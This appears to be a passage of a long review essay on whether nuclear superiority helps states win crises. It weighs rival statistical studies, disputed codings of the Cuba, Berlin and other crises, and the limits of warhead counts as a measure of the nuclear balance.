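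In their joint reply, as Gavin quotes it, the three men called qualitative methods "particularly ill equipped for assessing causality". Gavin pointed out that all three had used case studies in earlier work to show how their theories operated. Their defense of statistics was stronger, because a historian can show whether Kennedy was thinking about warheads but needs other crises to learn whether that was typical.

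Kroenig argues that nuclear weapons are always in the background when two nuclear-armed states confront each other, whether or not anyone mentions them. That is a reasonable argument for including crises in which no one did, and Sechser and Fuhrmann included non-nuclear threats for much the same reason. But including those crises is hard to reconcile with Kroenig's theory that superiority works by making a state willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. If there was almost no such risk over the Congo, the United States can't have won there by being more willing to run it. The more of the victories in Kroenig's data come from crises like that one, the more likely it is that something other than brinkmanship explains the correlation he found between superiority and winning.

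### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

Bell and Macdonald responded to the conflicting findings by arguing that nuclear crises don't share a single logic. They sort crises by two conditions.

The first is whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A side may have this incentive if its arsenal might not survive an attack, if it could destroy most of the opponent's weapons, or if it plans to use nuclear weapons early to make up for a weaker army. Its leaders must also see an advantage in using them first.

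The second condition is whether leaders can control escalation. This is easier when they have firm control of their own weapons, each side knows what would provoke the other, the fighting stays away from nuclear forces, and the two governments can talk. A controllable crisis can still become very violent, but only if leaders choose to escalate it.

| Type | Incentive to go first | Control | Does superiority help? | Example |
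|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | No | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | Only if the crisis nears nuclear use | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Not directly, though it may affect resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Yes | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

At Doklam, a disputed area where India, China and Bhutan meet, hundreds of troops faced each other, but neither government had much fear of nuclear war. Both had promised not to use nuclear weapons first and had built their arsenals to retaliate. The standoff ended with a return to the arrangement India wanted. Bell and Macdonald attribute this to India's stronger conventional position in the Himalayas. They call this type of crisis "stability-instability" because stability at the nuclear level makes smaller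 clashes safer to start.

Kargil differed because Pakistan openly threatened to use nuclear weapons first if India invaded. India knew roughly where the danger lay and kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, the boundary that divides Kashmir. In Cuba neither superpower stood to gain by striking first, but their leaders could easily have lost control of events. American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and the submarine's commander ordered the torpedo readied.

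A war with North Korea could combine both dangers. North Korea might fire early for fear of losing its weapons, the United States might attack early to destroy them, and the two governments have few reliable ways to communicate. Superiority could help in such a crisis because the stronger side might be able to disarm the weaker one. Bell and Macdonald expect superiority to help the United States much less against Russia.

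They suggest that the 2013 articles may disagree because the MCT data contain more stability-instability crises, where the nuclear balance is irrelevant, and the ICB data more staircase and firestorm crises, where it can matter. This is possible, but they did not classify either data set, and most of the MCT threats fall outside their scheme because only one side, or neither, had nuclear weapons. The nuclear balance also didn't directly decide any of the three real crises they examined. Their only example of a firestorm crisis, the type in which superiority should matter most, is hypothetical.

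In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long accept that nuclear crises differ in kind but propose another way of coding them. Until scholars agree on the coding, dividing 20 crises into four groups would give a researcher even more room to choose the answer.

### How far the findings are compatible

*How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that having nuclear weapons could add nothing to most compellent threats while a larger arsenal still helped in confrontations between nuclear powers, because the risk of nuclear use is higher when both sides have the weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data give this slight support, since nuclear challengers succeeded more often against nuclear-armed targets than against others. But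 that difference rests on only three successes, one of which is the doubtful case of Suez, and chance alone would produce at least three about one time in eight.

Superiority might also help a state hold its position without helping it extract concessions. Kroenig can count a state as a winner when it wanted only to keep what it had, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. If most of the 14 victories by superior states were of this defensive kind, both results could be right. Testing this would mean sorting those victories by which side demanded a change, which neither article does.

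Kroenig's theory gives some reason to expect this pattern. In its formula for resolve, a state's stakes multiply the effect of its warheads. Suppose winning is worth 1, and a larger arsenal improves its owner's worst outcome from −20 to −10. If submitting is worth −1, the larger arsenal raises resolve from 9.5 to 18 percent. If submitting is worth −3, because the state would lose something it already holds, resolve rises from 19 to 36 percent. The same warheads add about twice as much resolve when the state has twice as much at stake. Defenders often have more at stake, so by this reasoning superiority would help challengers less than defenders, though it would still help them.

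The conflict between the two studies may be smaller than the original articles suggest. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, reports that when Logan reworked Kroenig's models, superiority was not a significant factor in crisis outcomes. Higgins and colleagues had already shown that Kroenig's result weakens easily.

Kroenig does disagree with Sechser and Fuhrmann about whether a larger arsenal helps one nuclear power compel another. The best evidence that it can is the Cuban missile crisis, which both sides count as an American success. But the MCT data contain too few threats between nuclear powers, and too few challengers with the smaller arsenal, to settle the question.

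## Who won in Cuba, Berlin and the other disputed crises?

The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba in 1962, but President Kennedy promised publicly not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Whether this was a victory or a compromise depends on what each government originally wanted.

### From a crisis to a one or a zero

Under the ICB rule, a state wins if it achieves its "basic goals". To apply the rule, a coder has to decide which governments took part, when the crisis began, what each government wanted most and how much of it counted as success. This is hard because governments exaggerate their aims in public, add demands along the way, and later deny having wanted what they failed to get.

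Both states in a crisis can win because each has its own goals. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of ICB winners includes both the United States and the Soviet Union for Suez, which makes sense because both wanted Britain and France out of Egypt.

Kroenig counts a victory as one and everything else as zero. Higgins and colleagues object that compromising is a better result than surrendering. Suppose Norland wins five crises and gives in completely in five others, while Sudland gets half of what it wants in all ten of its crises. They have done equally well on average, but Kroenig's measure gives Norland a success rate of 50 percent and Sudland zero. The measure can also hide an advantage of having more warheads. If states with more warheads always compromised and states with fewer always surrendered, both groups would score zero.

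Reasonable coders often disagree about these crises. Higgins and colleagues proposed coding changes for eight of Kroenig's 20 crises. Three of the changes concern who won, and the others concern whether a state belongs in the data or which side had more warheads. Scholars also disagree about what the original ICB codes were. Sechser and Fuhrmann list no ICB winner for Korea in 1950, while Higgins and colleagues report that the ICB coders called it a Soviet victory and that Kroenig changed that code.

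### Cuba, 1962

If the basic American goal was to remove the missiles, the United States won, but why it wanted them out is less clear. Kennedy's speech of October 22 implied that the missiles would overturn the nuclear balance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. In private, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they did "not at all" change it, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, reports that Kennedy's advisers still rejected leaving the missiles in place because it was politically unacceptable. After American-backed exiles failed in their landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, Kennedy had written that he doubted his presidency could survive another such catastrophe. If he mainly wanted to avoid a public humiliation, keeping the Turkish deal secret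 helped him win.

Nikita Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, and after the Bay of Pigs he had good reason to expect another invasion. He also wanted to reduce the American lead in missiles that could reach the other side's territory. The United States already had Jupiter missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet border, which standard American accounts leave out, according to *Some Thoughts on Turkey and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Khrushchev largely succeeded if the basic Soviet goal was to protect Cuba, but failed if it was to catch up in missiles.

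Khrushchev's demands changed as his fear of an attack rose and fell. Downes and Glaser, drawing on historians who used Soviet archives, report that by October 25 he was convinced he could not keep the missiles in Cuba without a war. He first asked only for a promise not to invade. When the Americans didn't attack, he decided he could also ask them to remove the Jupiters, and he got both. Downes and Glaser conclude that each side had some success.

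Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba may not have been worth much. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, says the United States withdrew it on December 14, 1962, less than two months after Kennedy made it, though the United States never did invade. Musgrave, reviewing David Coleman's history *The Fourteenth Day*, writes that the crisis also helped settle the dispute over Berlin. The Soviets could threaten West Berlin and the Americans could now threaten Cuba, so each had a reason to leave the other's exposed ally alone.

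*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* reports that recent archival histories by Martin Sherwin and Serhii Plokhy tend to describe the crisis as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe rather than an American victory. The ICB outcome records only who got what, not how close the world came to disaster. Under the ICB rule, "victory" is a defensible score for the United States because it obtained its main demand, but the score leaves out what the United States gave in return.

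### Did the nuclear balance move Kennedy and Khrushchev?

According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and the Soviet Union had about 3,000. If nuclear superiority ever influences leaders, it should have done so in this crisis. But an American victory would not show that superiority caused it.

Two remarks made during the Cuban missile crisis suggest that American nuclear superiority mattered. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that the United States had the strategic advantage in a general war and that this was no time to run scared. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that Khrushchev had to live in greater fear of American nuclear weapons than Americans did of his. Taylor's remark links superiority to boldness, but it was advice that Kennedy did not have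 to accept, and Rusk was guessing at what Khrushchev thought.

McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said two decades later that superiority had played no important part. Green and Long distrust this testimony because both men were by then campaigning over nuclear policy and had spoken more favorably of superiority during the crisis. They also think the American advantage was greater than most scholars allow. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who helped sketch a surprise attack in 1961, later recalled having "a highly confident first strike". Under the plan, bombers would fly in low, beneath Soviet air defenses. The Soviet Union had only a handful of working intercontinental missiles and kept its own bombers at low readiness.

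The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy in 1961 that some Soviet weapons would probably hit the United States even if it attacked first. Bell and Macdonald, answering Green and Long, concede that the United States was superior but doubt that a president would see much use in a first strike if several American cities were destroyed in return. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), which traces the reasoning of key members of Kennedy's crisis committee, finds that the Soviets' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons did much to shape the members' choices. If so, whether the Soviets could hit back at all mattered more to them than how many warheads each side had.

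Kennedy's statements are mixed on whether the military balance mattered. Two weeks before the missile crisis, he argued that a confrontation over Berlin might be better now than later, because the balance would get worse. Green and Long treat this argument as the context for Cuba. Bell and Macdonald give more weight to what he said during the crisis, when he was more consistently skeptical.

The two pairs of scholars even read the same sentence in opposite ways. On October 29 Kennedy guessed that in an extreme case "everybody would use nuclear weapons". Green and Long think he went on to imply that a massive first strike would be better than using a few small weapons. Bell and Macdonald quote his next remark, that using any nuclear weapon risked things "getting out of control so quickly". Bell and Macdonald's reading fits the full quotation better. But the Stimson Center's 2026 paper goes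 too far in presenting Kennedy as having concluded that superiority was useless. A president who firmly held that view would not have wanted to hurry the Berlin confrontation.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985) that the strategic balance mattered, though he thought this offered little guidance for policy. According to Bell and Macdonald, he also found that the American ability to limit damage by destroying Soviet forces had little political importance to the Americans. Those findings are compatible if the balance affected Moscow more than Washington.

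The Soviet evidence shows that Khrushchev feared nuclear war, but not how much less he would have feared it with more warheads. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, two of the archival historians on whom Downes and Glaser rely, write that he came to believe a nuclear-era struggle could bring his country only "defeat and devastation". He might have felt the same with an equal arsenal, because he expected the Americans to invade Cuba and the fighting to turn nuclear. News that American forces had gone to their second-highest alert reached Moscow too late to influence his decision to withdraw the missiles.

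### Berlin, 1958–59 and 1961

In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that the United States, Britain and France leave West Berlin, which they had occupied since the Second World War. He set a deadline, extended it and eventually dropped it, and the Western powers stayed. Staying was surely their basic goal, but the ICB coders recorded no winner.

Khrushchev renewed the demand in 1961. That August, East Germany built the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from leaving through West Berlin. The ICB coders score this crisis as a Soviet victory, while Downes and Glaser count the Soviet threat as a failure. Each is right about a different goal. Khrushchev did not get the Western armies out, and he never signed the treaty with East Germany that would have challenged Western access to the city. But he kept his ally from losing much of its workforce, which may have been the more urgent problem.

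Downes and Glaser find little support in the authoritative accounts, including Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace*, for the claim that the Berlin crises led West Germany to give up nuclear weapons. Some people count this claimed effect as a third Soviet achievement.

Berlin offers better evidence than Cuba that American leaders relied on superiority. Green and Long, drawing heavily on Trachtenberg and Francis Gavin, say Kennedy deliberately based Western policy in Berlin on nuclear superiority. NATO planners assumed that a war over the city would become nuclear, and probably massive. In June 1961 Kennedy told Charles de Gaulle, the French president, that striking first was such an advantage that the United States could not risk waiting if the Soviets attacked, even with conventional forces. In January 1962 he said the nuclear deterrent could hold America's positions around the world although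 its ground forces did not match the communists'. This is evidence that superiority gave Kennedy confidence in defending West Berlin, but it doesn't show that superiority could have forced the removal of the wall.

Khrushchev threatened to match any Western buildup with his army. *Threading the Needle* recounts that he told John McCloy, a visiting former American diplomat, that he would answer one new American division in Germany with two, and a larger mobilization with 150 to 200. The United States had a large nuclear lead in both 1961 and 1962, yet on the ICB scores it lost the Berlin crisis and won the Cuban one. The Soviet Union had the stronger army around Berlin, and the United States had the stronger forces around Cuba. Local conventional strength therefore fits both scores, while the nuclear balance fits only the Cuban score.

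### Korea, the Congo, the Ussuri River and Taiwan

Who won in Korea depends on when the crisis started. The ICB coders treat the advance of American forces across the 38th parallel in late 1950 as a separate crisis for the Soviet Union. Higgins and colleagues describe the Soviet goal as keeping those forces out of Soviet territory and stopping their advance in the north. By December the Americans were back south of the parallel, so by that standard the Soviet Union won. Kroenig calls the result a stalemate. A coder who began in June, when North Korea invaded the South with Soviet support, could hardly call the Soviet Union the winner, because the invasion failed to unite the country under communist rule. Even in the later crisis, Chinese soldiers drove the Americans back, not Soviet nuclear weapons.

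Accounts disagree about how far the United States took part in the Congo hostage rescue of 1964. Higgins and colleagues note that some describe it as purely Belgian, and others mention only American transport and communications. American and Soviet forces never met. Higgins and colleagues would drop the case, and a Stimson Center commentary on Kroenig's book likewise says that conclusions about superiority rest on a few key crises that do not include the Congo.

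The widest disagreement is over the Sino-Soviet clash of 1969. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 soldiers. China agreed to resume border talks after Soviet nuclear threats that summer. The ICB coders recorded a stalemate, but Kroenig changed it to a Soviet victory. Higgins and colleagues say he justified the change only with Henry Kissinger's memoirs. They would change it back, because Mao had arguably achieved his domestic aims and Chinese troops stayed on Zhenbao after the September settlement.

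Higgins and colleagues overstate the agreement among historians when they say the consensus is that the Sino-Soviet border crisis ended in stalemate. Downes and Glaser cite several scholars who consider the outcome a success for Soviet nuclear compellence. Kroenig's coding is reasonable if Moscow mainly wanted talks and an end to the ambushes, but the ICB coding is better if it wanted China to accept the Soviet version of the border.

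In 1995 and 1996 China held military exercises near Taiwan to discourage it from moving toward independence, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier and other ships. Kroenig and the ICB coders both call this an American victory. Higgins and colleagues call it a draw because there is no evidence that China had planned to invade, and Taiwan did not declare independence. They also credit China with holding back support for independence, but this is doubtful because Taiwanese voters reelected President Lee Teng-hui, whom Beijing accused of separatism, with 54 percent of the vote in March 1996. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that even if the United States did win, its ships could at most have deterred China and did not make it give anything up.

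Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of winners makes it possible to work out how each alternative would change Kroenig's totals of 14 wins for states with more warheads and four for states with fewer:

| Crisis | Kroenig's code | Alternative | Wins with more warheads | Wins with fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | No winner | Soviet victory | 14 | 5 |
| Berlin, 1958–59 | No winner | Western victory | 15 | 5 |
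| Berlin, 1961 | Soviet victory | No winner | 12 | 3 |
| Cuba, 1962 | American victory | Compromise | 13 | 4 |
| Congo, 1964 | American victory | Dropped | 13 | 4 |
| Ussuri River, 1969 | Soviet victory | Stalemate | 13 | 4 |
| Taiwan, 1995–96 | American victory | Stalemate | 13 | 4 |

None of these changes does much by itself. Changing the two Berlin crises affects both totals because Britain had fewer warheads than the Soviet Union and the United States had more. Making all seven changes would leave the states with more warheads with nine wins (36 percent) and the states with fewer with five (20 percent). Even if every row were independent, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in five. Few people would accept all seven changes, but each is defensible.

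### Drawing the disputed codes at random

Researchers usually test a disputed code by changing it and running the model again. This treats the new code as certain. Higgins and colleagues wanted to know how much confidence in their revisions a reader would need before the superiority result stopped being significant. They adapted a technique that statisticians use to fill in missing data:

1. Choose a probability that each proposed revision is correct, such as 20 percent.
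2. Draw every disputed code at random, using the revision 20 percent of the time and Kroenig's code otherwise.
3. Run Kroenig's full model on the resulting data, with the stronger small-sample correction to the standard errors.
4. Repeat the draw until there are 200 data sets, then combine the 200 estimates.
5. Do it all again for every probability from zero to 100 percent, in steps of five points.

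The combined estimate is the average of the 200. Its uncertainty has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the data sets + (1 + 1/200) × variance between them

The first part is the ordinary uncertainty from having few crises. The second grows when the estimate depends on which codes were drawn for the disputed crises. Suppose the average estimate is 1.1 and its standard error within a typical data set is 0.6, so p = 0.07. If the 200 estimates also vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total variance is about 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. The standard error rises to 0.67 and p to 0.10.

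Higgins and colleagues used a lenient significance level of 10 percent because the result had already failed at 5 percent. When they considered all seven of their revisions, about 5 percent confidence in them was enough to make superiority insignificant. One revision treats neither India nor Pakistan as superior in the crises of 1999 and 2001–02. Without it, the confidence required rose to about 20 percent. When they considered only the original ICB codes for Korea and 1969, it was about 50 percent, so a reader who trusts the ICB coders and Kroenig equally on those two crises would not find the result significant.

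The 5 percent figure is less damaging than it sounds. If each of the seven revisions has a 5 percent chance of being made, about 70 percent of the simulated data sets would contain none. Such small changes could matter only because the original p-value, 0.072, was already close to the threshold. The simulation also gives every revision the same probability, though the case for dropping the Congo is much stronger than the case for calling Korea a Soviet victory.

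The 50 percent figure is more informative, because it involves only two outcomes, each with an established alternative. It shows that the data are consistent with superiority having no effect, but not that superiority has none. Cuba is a clear American victory in all the simulated data sets, because Higgins and colleagues did not question that coding.

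## Is a warhead count the right measure of superiority?

Even if scholars agreed on who won each crisis, they would still have to decide which side had the nuclear advantage. In Kroenig's theory, the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war has the advantage. Kroenig tested the theory by counting warheads, and most later studies have also used warhead counts.

A warhead count leaves out much of what determines how badly each side would suffer. A warhead needs a missile or aircraft that can reach the target. Its yield, or explosive power, affects how much it destroys, and its accuracy affects whether it can destroy a missile in a concrete silo. An enemy can hit missiles at known sites more easily than missiles on submarines. A government also needs warning of an attack and a command system that can still transmit an order to fire, or it may be unable to fire its surviving weapons. The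 other side's defenses may also stop some of the warheads it does fire.

The size of the US lead over China depends on which warheads are counted. Kristensen and Korda (2022), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2022*, estimated that the United States had 1,744 deployed warheads, 3,708 including those in reserve, and 5,428 including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) reports that China added 60 warheads in 2022, an increase of 17 percent, which implies a total of about 410. The United States was therefore ahead by about 4 to 1, 9 to 1 or 13 to 1, depending on the count. The Carnegie paper gives a ratio of almost 18 to 1, higher than any of these.

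### How the superior side changes with the measure

Two warheads against one and 20,000 against 10,000 both give the better-armed state a nuclear ratio of 0.67, but the first lead is one warhead and the second is 10,000. Researchers who use the ratio assume that the two leads are worth the same, while those who use the difference assume that the second is worth 10,000 times as much. Neither assumption is plausible. A state that destroys its opponent's only warhead is safe from nuclear retaliation, but a state that destroys 99 percent of 10,000 warheads still faces the remaining 100.

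The ratio and the difference show the same state ahead, but other measures may not. Suppose Norland keeps its 300 warheads in fixed silos, while Sudland keeps its 100 warheads, each with a larger yield, on submarines. A surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of Norland's warheads but only 20 percent of Sudland's. Norland also has defenses that would stop three-quarters of the warheads fired at it.

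| Measure | Norland | Sudland | Superior side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 300 | 100 | Norland |
| Total yield, in megatons | 30 | 50 | Sudland |
| Warheads left after a surprise attack | 30 | 80 | Sudland |
| Surviving warheads that get past defenses | 30 | 20 | Norland |
| Can land at least 10 warheads in retaliation | Yes | Yes | Neither |

Kroenig's theory calls for counting the warheads that would land, because they do the damage. Glaser would care mainly about whether each side can retaliate at all. In this example, the plain count agrees with Kroenig's measure. But if Norland's defenses stopped only half of the incoming warheads, 40 would land on Norland and 30 on Sudland, and Sudland would be superior by Kroenig's measure.

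Kroenig argues that warhead counts correlate with fuller measures of nuclear strength, and that no other data exist for every nuclear state in every year. He is mostly right about the data. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, note that nobody can separate deployed warheads from stored ones, or long-range from battlefield ones, for every state and year. Even the totals are partly guesses. Estimates of Israel's arsenal since the mid-1980s range from 70 to 400 warheads, and the Stimson Center pointed out that no decision-maker could be sure of the balance between India and Pakistan during the Kargil war.

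Warhead counts match other measures of strength in some periods but not in others. In 1962 the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union by almost any measure. By the late 1970s some measures favored the United States and others favored the Soviet Union.

### Who was ahead in the late 1970s?

The Soviet Union began putting several warheads on each of its land-based missiles in 1974. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used newly available Soviet documents to reconstruct the buildup. By 1979 the Soviet Union had more warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, and its missiles could carry more weight. The United States still had more strategic (long-range) warheads in total, and its forces were more likely to survive an attack.

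These distinctions affect the crisis data. Kroenig counts battlefield weapons too, which gives the United States fewer warheads than the Soviet Union when the Soviets invaded Afghanistan in 1979, although the Carnegie Endowment paper describes the two totals as roughly equal. Counting only strategic warheads would apparently make the United States the superior side in a crisis it failed to win. Higgins and colleagues found that removing this one crisis could make Kroenig's result statistically insignificant, so recoding the United States as superior might well do the same.

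American officials at the time worried less about totals than about whether Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. That depends heavily on accuracy, which analysts measure by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *r*, then

probability of destroying the silo = 1 − (1/2)^((r/CEP)²)

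Suppose *r* is 350 meters. With a CEP of 250 meters, one warhead has a 74 percent chance of destroying the silo, and an attack with two warheads per silo would leave about 66 of 1,000 silos intact. With a CEP of 400 meters, the chance falls to 41 percent, and about 346 silos would survive.

US intelligence made an error of about this size. It put the CEP of the missiles that the Soviet Union began deploying in 1979 at 220 to 280 meters. Flight-test records that Podvig found show about 400 meters for one of these missiles and similar results for the others. He calculates that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy American silos in 1991 barely matched what US intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

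Many American officials and commentators nevertheless feared a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, when Moscow could exploit its advantage to expand its influence. The Soviet Union did not have the capability they feared. Even if it had, American submarines and bombers could have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy without using any silo-based missiles, by the US government's own estimates.

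### What leaders thought they were comparing

The statistical studies assume that warhead counts are a suitable measure of superiority and that governments know the balance. Logan disputes both assumptions with archival documents and interviews from the United States and the Soviet Union. He finds that governments considered many characteristics of nuclear forces, including some that nobody can count, and that they often had wrong or incomplete information about the size, makeup and arrangement of the other side's forces. Their judgements were inconsistent and subjective, and the two sides used different standards. Logan also repeated two prominent statistical studies with new data and found that the results depended on how he measured the balance.

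Other Cold War evidence supports him. In the mid-1950s the two superpowers feared different wars. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), Americans feared a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", a surprise long-range attack. Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and feared another, this time with nuclear artillery. A battlefield weapon in West Germany could therefore matter a great deal to Moscow while making Washington feel little safer.

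The two sides also disagreed about how well such weapons worked. A study by IDA, an American defense research institute, describes the US Army's nuclear demolition charges and the Davy Crockett, a portable gun that fired a small nuclear warhead. American exercises suggested that these weapons were almost useless, but the same exercises helped convince the Soviets that they were highly effective.

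Soviet commanders misunderstood why American missile silos stood close together and had relatively little protection. Americans saw this as a weakness, but the commanders, who had seen the silos in satellite photographs, concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the evidence in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, a collection of interviews that a Pentagon contractor had conducted as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Virtually all the interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike, and they had not felt secure even when the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles.

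Retired officers have reasons to present their country as defensive, and the contractor's analysts acknowledged that memories fade and are selective. Podvig's documents offer some independent support for the officers' account. They show that the Soviet program aimed to build forces that could survive an attack, and that Soviet missiles were too inaccurate for a reliable disarming strike.

The interviews also suggest that the number of Soviet missiles was a poor guide to Soviet strategy. According to several officials, the defense industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces requested and kept obsolete ones in production. When some people proposed building fewer missiles, industry officials objected that this would cause unemployment. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had so much influence.

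### What mistaken measures do to a regression

If governments act on what they believe about the nuclear balance, a researcher who uses actual warhead counts will sometimes misidentify which state thought it was ahead. The effect on the results depends on whether these errors are random.

Random mistakes in labeling states as superior or inferior usually make a real advantage look smaller. Suppose that states that believe they are superior win 60 percent of their crises, states that believe they are inferior win 20 percent, and there are equal numbers of each. If a researcher mislabels a quarter of each group, the states labeled superior win 50 percent of the time and those labeled inferior win 30 percent. The apparent advantage shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20. This possibility favors Kroenig, who found an effect despite using a crude measure. It also weakens Sechser and Fuhrmann's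 finding that arsenal size made no difference to compellent threats.

But the mistakes may not be random. Warheads and conventional strength nearly always went together in Kroenig's data, so a warhead count may partly measure the size of armies, and the estimated effect could then be too large. This danger seems at least as serious.

Even a better count would not measure what each government believed about the balance. The nuclear ratios of two opponents add up to one, so if one state is behind, the other must be ahead, but both governments can believe they are behind. In the late 1970s many American officials thought the Soviet Union was gaining a dangerous advantage, while Soviet officers feared an American first strike. Both governments might then have behaved like the weaker side. The two sides could also agree about the balance and both be wrong. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Mutual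 Benefits of Exaggerating the Soviet Union's Nuclear Weapons* describes how American officials warned in the late 1950s that the balance was tilting decisively toward Moscow, and Soviet leaders confirmed it because they wanted to look strong.

### Larger gaps and other measures

Fanlo and Sukin still used warhead counts but did not treat small leads as superiority. They set a minimum gap, such as twice as many warheads, and dropped every crisis with a smaller gap. They compared how often the better-armed and worse-armed states won the remaining crises, then repeated the comparison with other minimum gaps.

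According to the Carnegie Endowment summary of their work, superior states no longer had an advantage when superiority was defined as at least a two-to-one lead in warheads. In crises where one side had at least 18 times as many warheads as the other, the weaker state deterred the stronger 82 percent of the time. With a lead of at least 50 to one, the stronger state never won, unless one includes the Soviet Union's dispute with France over Berlin in 1961, when France had no usable nuclear weapons.

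But each increase in the minimum gap leaves fewer crises, so "never" describes very few cases. A state with a large numerical lead may also still be vulnerable to a few well-hidden warheads. Fanlo and Sukin partly addressed this by also testing a stricter definition of superiority, which required at least three times as many warheads and a secure second-strike capability. They found no dependable advantage under that definition either.

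Kroenig himself has worked with fuller data. He and Robert Trager recorded the number of warheads that each nuclear state had, along with its missiles, bombers and missile submarines, and worked out which opponents it could reach. They call the balance between two states stable if neither has a first-strike advantage, and they measure stability in three ways:

- **Strike stability:** each state can reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland.
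- **Ratio stability:** each state can do so, and neither has 75 percent or more of the pair's warheads. At 75 percent, a state can aim three warheads at each of its opponent's.
- **Stability index:** a score from 0 to 5 that rises as both states acquire more warheads and more ways to deliver them.

The three measures can produce very different results. In the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers could reach each other with missiles, bombers and submarines, so the balance would count as stable by the first definition. The United States had about 90 percent of the warheads, so the balance would count as unstable by the second. The index would give the balance a 4, close to the maximum, because both sides had more than 1,000 warheads. None of the three directly measures how many Soviet weapons would have survived an American attack, which Kennedy's advisers wanted to know when they considered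 a first strike in 1961.

Kroenig and Trager used these measures to study how often nuclear-armed states clash, not who wins. Their data for 1950 to 1992 contain 624 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year. Military disputes, which range from threats of force to wars, occurred in 10 percent of the stable observations and 4 percent of the unstable ones. After adjusting for other factors, Kroenig and Trager estimated that stability raised the yearly chance of a dispute about tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 percent. These estimates are very imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals running from almost zero to 0.4 percent for unstable pairs and almost zero to 3.4 percent for stable ones.

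The result held when Kroenig and Trager excluded the main pairs of nuclear rivals (the United States with the Soviet Union, and India with Pakistan). Strike stability doesn't depend on how many warheads each side has, so the finding suggests that being able to reach an opponent affects behavior regardless of the count. But powerful states are more likely both to build long-range weapons and to get into disputes. Kroenig and Trager tried to adjust for this with a general index of national power, which is a rough substitute for knowing why each state built its forces.

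Researchers can measure the nuclear balance between two particular states in much more detail. Milne (2017), a Princeton dissertation, used interviews and calculations of what would survive a nuclear exchange to assess the balance between the United States and China. The Federation of American Scientists is working with another nonprofit to estimate how many targets in Russia and China the United States could threaten. Such work comes closer to Kroenig's idea of superiority than a warhead count does, but repeating it for every nuclear crisis since 1945 would require information about forces, war plans and defenses that many governments still keep secret.

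### Advantages the opponent could not see

A government may also hide an advantage from its opponent. Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that during the Cold War the United States learned to track Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles much better than most analysts believed. If so, the Soviet second-strike capability was less secure than it looked.

*Just Like Yesterday?* explains how such tracking could contribute to a disarming attack, drawing on Green's work and that of Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. The attacker would disrupt the enemy's command system to delay retaliation, and use the delay to destroy the enemy's forces. The attacker's defenses would then have to stop only a small, disorganized response. Green, Lieber and Press claim only that such an attack could become possible whatever the warhead totals, not that it would be easy or appealing.

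A secret advantage can make a state bolder without making its opponent more cautious. Suppose Norland and Sudland have equal arsenals and each will run a risk of up to 18 percent before conceding. Norland then secretly learns to follow Sudland's submarines, which improves its worst outcome from −10 to −5 and raises the risk it will run from 18 to 33 percent. If the risk starts at 3 percent and rises by three points each turn, Sudland escalates at 18 percent because it expects Norland to concede on the next turn. Norland escalates instead, and Sudland gives up on the eighth turn. By then the two states have run a combined 60 percent chance of accidental war.

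Sudland would have conceded at the start if it had known that Norland was tracking its submarines. But Norland can't reveal the tracking without giving Sudland a reason to build quieter submarines, which would eliminate the advantage. Measured by warhead count, the two states would appear equal throughout the crisis.

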